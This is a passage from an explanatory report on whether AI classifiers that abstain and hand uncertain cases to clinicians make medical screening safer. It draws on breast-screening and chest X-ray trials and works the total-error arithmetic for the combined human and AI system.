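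Those who rely on statistical bounds must concede that "99% confidence" only accounts for bad luck in drawing the labelled sample. It doesn't cover the possibility that next year's patients will be different. Similarly, if a scanner is replaced, collecting ten times as many labelled scans from the old one gives a tighter bound on the old scanner's error rate, which may differ from the new scanner's.

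Designing a system to handle refusals safely helps only if a refusal occurs. On an unfamiliar input, the classifier may answer instead, and a learned check may accept that answer. This approach works best when the check uses a physical measurement, like the altimeter that overrules a drone's camera.

Adelard seems right to distrust confidence scores as support for reliability claims, but the scores still have some use when conditions change. On the mice and rats, abstaining on the least certain cases still removed many errors, especially with an ensemble.

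A safety case based on failure counts depends on a forecast of how often each situation will occur, so it leaves out failures in any situation the forecast misses. Developers can partly address this by using the design of Zhou and Wang's audit. If the labelled scans come from seven hospitals, they can leave out each hospital in turn, set the threshold on the other six, test on the one left out and report the worst result alongside the average. This can reveal a weakness before the classifier is installed. A pass is some evidence that the classifier will cope at an eighth hospital, but much weaker evidence than seven thousand scans would suggest, because the scans come from only seven hospitals.

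## Does handing unsure cases to people make the whole system safer?

When a classifier abstains, a person usually has to decide instead, and that person makes mistakes too. Selective risk leaves those mistakes out. For the classifier and the person together,

total error = coverage × selective risk + (1 − coverage) × h

where h is the person's error rate on the cases the classifier left unanswered.

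In the Exeter trauma trials, the classifier that Bailey and colleagues built answered for 990 of the 1,091 severely injured patients and got 97 wrong. It abstained on the other 101, and would have got 43 of those wrong. A clinician who took over the 101 would reduce the total number of errors only by getting fewer than 43 wrong, so the break-even value of h is about 43%. If the clinician got 20 wrong, the total error rate would fall from 12.8% to 10.7%. The 9% that Bailey and colleagues report would require the clinician to get all 101 right.

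If clinicians used to judge every patient, the hospital also has to compare the new arrangement with the old one. The two differ only on the 990 patients the classifier answered for, so the new arrangement is better only if clinicians would have misjudged more than 97 of them. Bailey and colleagues did not test any clinicians, so their trial settles neither comparison.

### How the gain can disappear

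Cases that are hard for the classifier may be hard for people too. The trauma classifier used four variables, and a clinician who saw only those four would probably struggle with the same patients. A clinician at the bedside knows more, and the gain from handing over a case depends largely on this extra information.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyses a related problem, in which people see an AI's advice and treat it as independent of what they already know. Suppose a radiologist and an AI each put the chance of a tumour at 80%, starting from even odds. The combined chance would be 94% if their evidence were independent, but it is still 80% if both rely on the same shadow, in which case a radiologist who concludes 94% is overconfident. The paper proves that when the overlap is severe, the AI alone does better than the pair as soon as it is more capable than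 the person. With less overlap, the AI must be clearly more capable than the person before it does better alone.

Abstentions also take up people's time. At the moderate threshold in the first section's table, the made-up classifier makes nine confident errors in 1,000 cases and abstains on 100. At the high threshold, it makes two and abstains on 300. If reviewers get 5% of their cases wrong, the whole system makes 14 errors at the moderate threshold and 17 at the high one. The stricter threshold is worse because reviewers make ten errors on the extra 200 cases, where the classifier would have made seven. If the extra work also makes reviewers hurry and their error rate doubles, the total at the high threshold rises to 32, not far below the 39 errors of a classifier that never abstains.

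Reviewers can also reject a correct answer. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* used the records of 50,000 women from two NHS centres to study the effect of replacing one of two human readers with AI. Twenty-two readers settled the 8,732 cases that needed arbitration. They corrected false alarms from the AI but also overruled it on some women whose cancers were found later.

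The largest loss in safety may come from the cases that are not handed over, because people may check them less carefully. Suppose clinicians used to review all 1,091 of the trauma classifier's answers and caught half of its 140 errors, leaving 70. Now the classifier marks 990 answers as sure, and the clinicians concentrate on the other 101. They get only 20 of those wrong, but they catch just a tenth of the 97 errors among the sure answers, leaving 87. The total rises from 70 errors to 107. These catch rates are invented, but the example shows why a trial has to measure errors in the whole system, including those in answers marked as sure.

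### What the breast-screening trials measured

Breast screening has the best evidence, because many programmes already have two radiologists read every mammogram and later learn which women developed cancer.

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (2023) introduced CoDoC, a program that learns when to use an AI model's answer and when to leave the decision to clinicians. On a de-identified set of past mammograms, it produced 25% fewer false positives than two readers with arbitration in a UK programme, without missing more cancers. Google DeepMind (2023), one of its developers, describes the settings as hypothetical. Because the test used past cases, it cannot show how clinicians behave when they know that a machine has left them the hard ones.

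Three later studies used AI during actual screening. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the German study PRAIM. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the final results of MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes AITIC, a trial in the Spanish city of Córdoba.

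| Study | What the AI decided | Who handled the other cases | How researchers counted missed cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoDoC | Some cases alone, in a replay of old data | Clinicians, through their past decisions | False negatives in the old data |
| PRAIM | Nothing alone; it tagged images "normal" or raised an alert | Two radiologists read every woman's images | Not yet counted; follow-up takes two to three years |
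| MASAI | Nothing alone; it chose between one reader and two | One radiologist for lower risk scores, two for the highest | Cancers diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years |
| AITIC | Cleared low-risk images alone | Two radiologists with AI support | Cancers that ordinary double reading of the same images found |

PRAIM comes closest to abstention as the term is used here. The AI tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal, marked 1.5% as highly suspicious, and made no prediction for the rest. The final analysis covered 461,818 women, and the 119 radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI. After adjusting for those choices, Eisemann and colleagues reported detection rates of 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without. The recall rate, the share of women called back for more tests, hardly changed.

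More than half of the increase was ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of breast cancer that may never become dangerous. The rise in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, was small enough to be due to chance. Several members of the team worked for Vara, the company that makes the AI.

The alerts in PRAIM were few enough for people to handle. If a radiologist judged an image normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, the software marked the area and prompted a second look. This happened in 2,233 of 260,739 examinations. Radiologists accepted about half of the alerts, which led to 204 women being diagnosed with cancer, or one for every 11 alerts shown. Nobody yet knows how many cancers were among the alerts they rejected.

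The evidence on over-reliance is mixed. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on images tagged as normal and 30 seconds on images without a prediction. Normal images are usually quicker to read, so this difference alone is not worrying. But the AI group found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations tagged as normal, while the control group, whose radiologists did not see the tags, found 25 among 107,164. At the control group's rate, the AI group would have found about 36. Radiologists may have missed some because they trusted the tag. However, these counts are unadjusted, and careless reading would not explain why the AI group recalled a slightly larger share of the women with "normal" tags than the control group did.

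### Fewer readings, with and without a person

MASAI gives stronger evidence because it randomly assigned almost 106,000 women. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, images with risk scores from 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those with a score of 10 went to two. The AI also marked suspicious areas. The trial therefore tested whether one radiologist could safely replace two on images the AI scored below 10.

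In the AI group, 1.55 women per 1,000 developed an interval cancer, one that appears after a normal screening result, compared with 1.76 in the control group. The ratio is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end of that interval is below 1.20, the limit Gommers and colleagues had set for calling AI no worse, but the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. The headline of Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, "Fewer missed cancer cases", matches the counts, 82 with AI and 93 in the control group, but chance could easily explain the difference.

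Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, and specificity stayed at 98.5%. Together with the interval cancers, these figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. Screening with AI therefore found about 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the extra cancers would presumably have shown up at a later screening or not at all. Even so, the AI group did at least about as well with 44% less reading, which is an achievement for a programme short of radiologists.

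AITIC went further and let the AI clear images alone, although every image also had ordinary double reading. The AI cleared 19,917 of 31,301 examinations. This strategy found 228 cancers, compared with 198 for double reading, but it raised the recall rate from 4.8% to 5.5% and missed the target of keeping recalls within 5% of the usual rate.

The AI strategy also missed 24 cancers that double reading found. The AI had cleared 11 of these alone. The other 13 were in images that radiologists read with the AI's help, so more than half of the known extra misses were in cases that people handled. ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), from the company that makes the AI, compares the 11 with 54 cancers that double reading missed. The fair comparison is 24 with 54, which still favours the AI strategy.

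ScreenPoint also reports that, for 91% of the cancers the AI missed, only one of the two ordinary readers had noticed the cancer. This suggests that people often find these cancers difficult too. The trial could not count interval cancers, so any cancer that both strategies missed is absent from its results. ScreenPoint states that regulators have not cleared the product for use without a radiologist.

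### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

Some chest X-ray software is meant to work without a radiologist when it finds nothing wrong. Oxipit has a CE mark, which allows it to sell such software in the EU. UK radiation rules require a human operator to sign the final report, so Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that the law currently prohibits autonomous reports.

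*AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent trial at five NHS hospital sites, in which the AI analysed X-rays without affecting anyone's care. The AI called 12,422 of 63,083 X-rays normal. Experts reviewed the cases where it disagreed with the radiologists' reports and found 31 clinically significant misses. The published miss rate of 0.05% is a share of all the X-rays. Among those the AI would have cleared, the rate is 0.25%. Neither figure includes disease that the radiologists also missed.

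An AI can have a low error rate among the images it clears without finding most of the disease. The table uses counts from *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026), a review of 11 studies.

| People screened | Images called normal | Abnormal images among them | Share of "normal" answers that were wrong | Share of all abnormal images missed |
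|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow, general population | 315,491 | 290 | 0.09% | 0.1% |
| United Arab Emirates, visa applicants | 936,252 | 749 | 0.08% | 3.8% |
| India, general population | 1,010,825 | 1,011 | 0.10% | 33% |
| Denmark, hospital patients | 130 | 10 | 7.7% | 0.9% |

The Indian program's "normal" answers were wrong about as rarely as the Moscow program's, yet it missed a third of the abnormal images. Only 0.3% of its images were abnormal, so nearly any "normal" answer would have been right. In Denmark, 72% of the images were abnormal. The AI there found 99% of them, but one in 13 of its "normal" answers was wrong. Before a hospital stops reading cleared images, it therefore needs to know both the share of abnormal images the program misses and the share of its "normal" answers that are wrong.

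The Moscow figures come from actual use and look the best, but they need checking. Vasilev and colleagues, who also ran that study, report no false alarms among more than 575,000 images. They count 45% of the images as abnormal, although they give the usual range as 1% to 20%. They may have counted every image as abnormal unless the AI cleared it. If so, the true share of disease missed would be higher than 0.1%.

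People miss disease too. *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, the Danish study in the table, found that radiologists identified 72.3% of abnormal images in their ordinary reports. But the AI could have correctly cleared only 7.8% of all images, so almost all the work would have stayed with the radiologists.

The work left for radiologists is also harder. Nash and colleagues warn that radiologists who no longer see normal images may tire faster and lose their sense of what normal looks like. They suggest mixing some normal images back in and having radiologists read a random sample of the cleared ones. The sample would have to be large, because at the miss rate in the NHS trial, checking 1,000 cleared X-rays would turn up only two or three significant misses.

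### Whether a confidence value helps people decide

Showing people how sure the AI is could help them decide when to overrule it, but in experiments the effect depends heavily on how sure the people are themselves. *Why not both?* (2023) found that people gained mainly when they were unsure and the model was highly confident. This is useful when the model is right, but unsure people are also the least able to notice when it is confidently wrong.

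In simulated tasks in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants handed tasks to the AI less often when their self-confidence was high, even after the analysis accounted for how accurate they thought the AI was. Self-confidence measured before the first task did not clearly predict how often they did this. A confidence display can therefore also fail if an expert who is wrongly sure ignores a good warning.

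In *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* (2026), Ahmadinejad, Sadighi and colleagues tested an AI risk score with four junior radiologists in Iran. Each read 300 cases, first alone and then with a score from 0 to 100 and the suspicious areas marked. With the AI involved, sensitivity rose from 54.8% to 83.9% and specificity from 83.6% to 91.1%. In one arrangement, the AI decided the cases that the radiologists had marked as uncertain, whereas deferral usually passes the AI's uncertain cases to people.

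These are large gains, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of the score. The radiologists saw it together with the marked areas, and they always looked at the image a second time, which might have helped even without AI. A fifth of the cases were cancers, compared with well under 1% in ordinary screening. The study also excluded cases that expert radiologists had originally rated "probably benign", a category that calls for follow-up, so some of the most ambiguous images were missing.

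A fairer experiment would show all participants the same answers and marked areas, but give the confidence value to only half of the participants. It would also include enough confident errors to measure how many of them participants catch. Until someone tests a given system this way, its safety case should not assume that displaying a percentage makes people better at overruling the system.

### When abstention falls on some patients more than others

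Equal selective risk across groups does not make a system equally safe for them. Suppose a classifier is wrong in 1% of its answers for two groups of patients, but abstains on 5% of one group and 30% of the other. If the people who review the abstained cases get 10% of them wrong, the total error is about 1.5% for the first group and 3.7% for the second. If the reviewers are almost never wrong, the second group is slightly safer but waits longer.

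X-ray programs already divide patients in this way. The Radiological Society of North America's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-Rays* reports that the Danish AI could have cleared 11.6% of outpatients' X-rays, compared with 7.8% overall. This difference is not in itself a fault, because outpatients have more normal images. The definition of "normal" matters more. Nash and colleagues point out that an image can be normal for an elderly patient with chronic lung disease but not for a healthy young adult. Software that accepts only perfectly clear lungs as normal would send nearly all such elderly patients to a radiologist, including those with no new findings.

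Confident errors can also cluster in one type of examination. In AITIC, nine of the 11 cancers that the AI cleared were in tomosynthesis examinations, which build a three-dimensional image. The AI cleared about 9,100 tomosynthesis examinations and 10,800 ordinary mammograms, so its known miss rate was roughly five times as high for tomosynthesis. Eleven cancers are too few to estimate this ratio precisely.

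Evidence on whether AI performs worse for minority ethnic groups is mixed. Nash and colleagues cite studies in which chest X-ray software had lower sensitivity for these groups. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* found no systematic demographic disparities when it tested Google's AI on 115,973 NHS mammograms. When the AI then ran at 12 sites without affecting care, its threshold needed adjusting because the new images differed from the old ones. A threshold carried over from one hospital could therefore overload the radiologists at another or send them too few of the doubtful cases.

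### When people have only seconds

Screening is an easy setting for handing over cases because the radiologist is already looking at the image and can take longer over it. In PRAIM, radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds on images with an alert. If either reader was suspicious, a group discussed the case before anyone recalled the woman. A driver or air traffic controller may have to notice the request, work out what is happening and act in less time than a radiologist takes to read an image.

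The total-error formula still applies, but h has to include answers that come too late. At the level crossing described earlier, suppose the signaller responds within 60 seconds after 95% of abstentions and judges 98% of those pictures correctly. If a late response were dangerous, h would be about 7%. But the signal stays red until someone responds, so a late response only causes a delay, and the rate of wrong judgements is about 2%. In a car that cannot stop safely, a late response is dangerous, so the 7% figure is the relevant one.

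The screening trials' error rates and time savings do not carry over to such settings, and neither do reassuring figures for "normal" answers. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* describes an emergency department where 99.7% of the AI's "no collapsed lung" answers were right. Only four of the 346 patients had a collapsed lung, and the AI missed one. The review warns against applying the figure to major trauma, where collapsed lungs are more common.

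The risk that people will stop checking confident answers probably carries over to controllers and drivers, because they do not have time to check. Measuring this risk requires a simulator in which they do their normal work while abstentions and confident errors occur without warning. The test should count late responses and unnoticed errors as well as wrong decisions.
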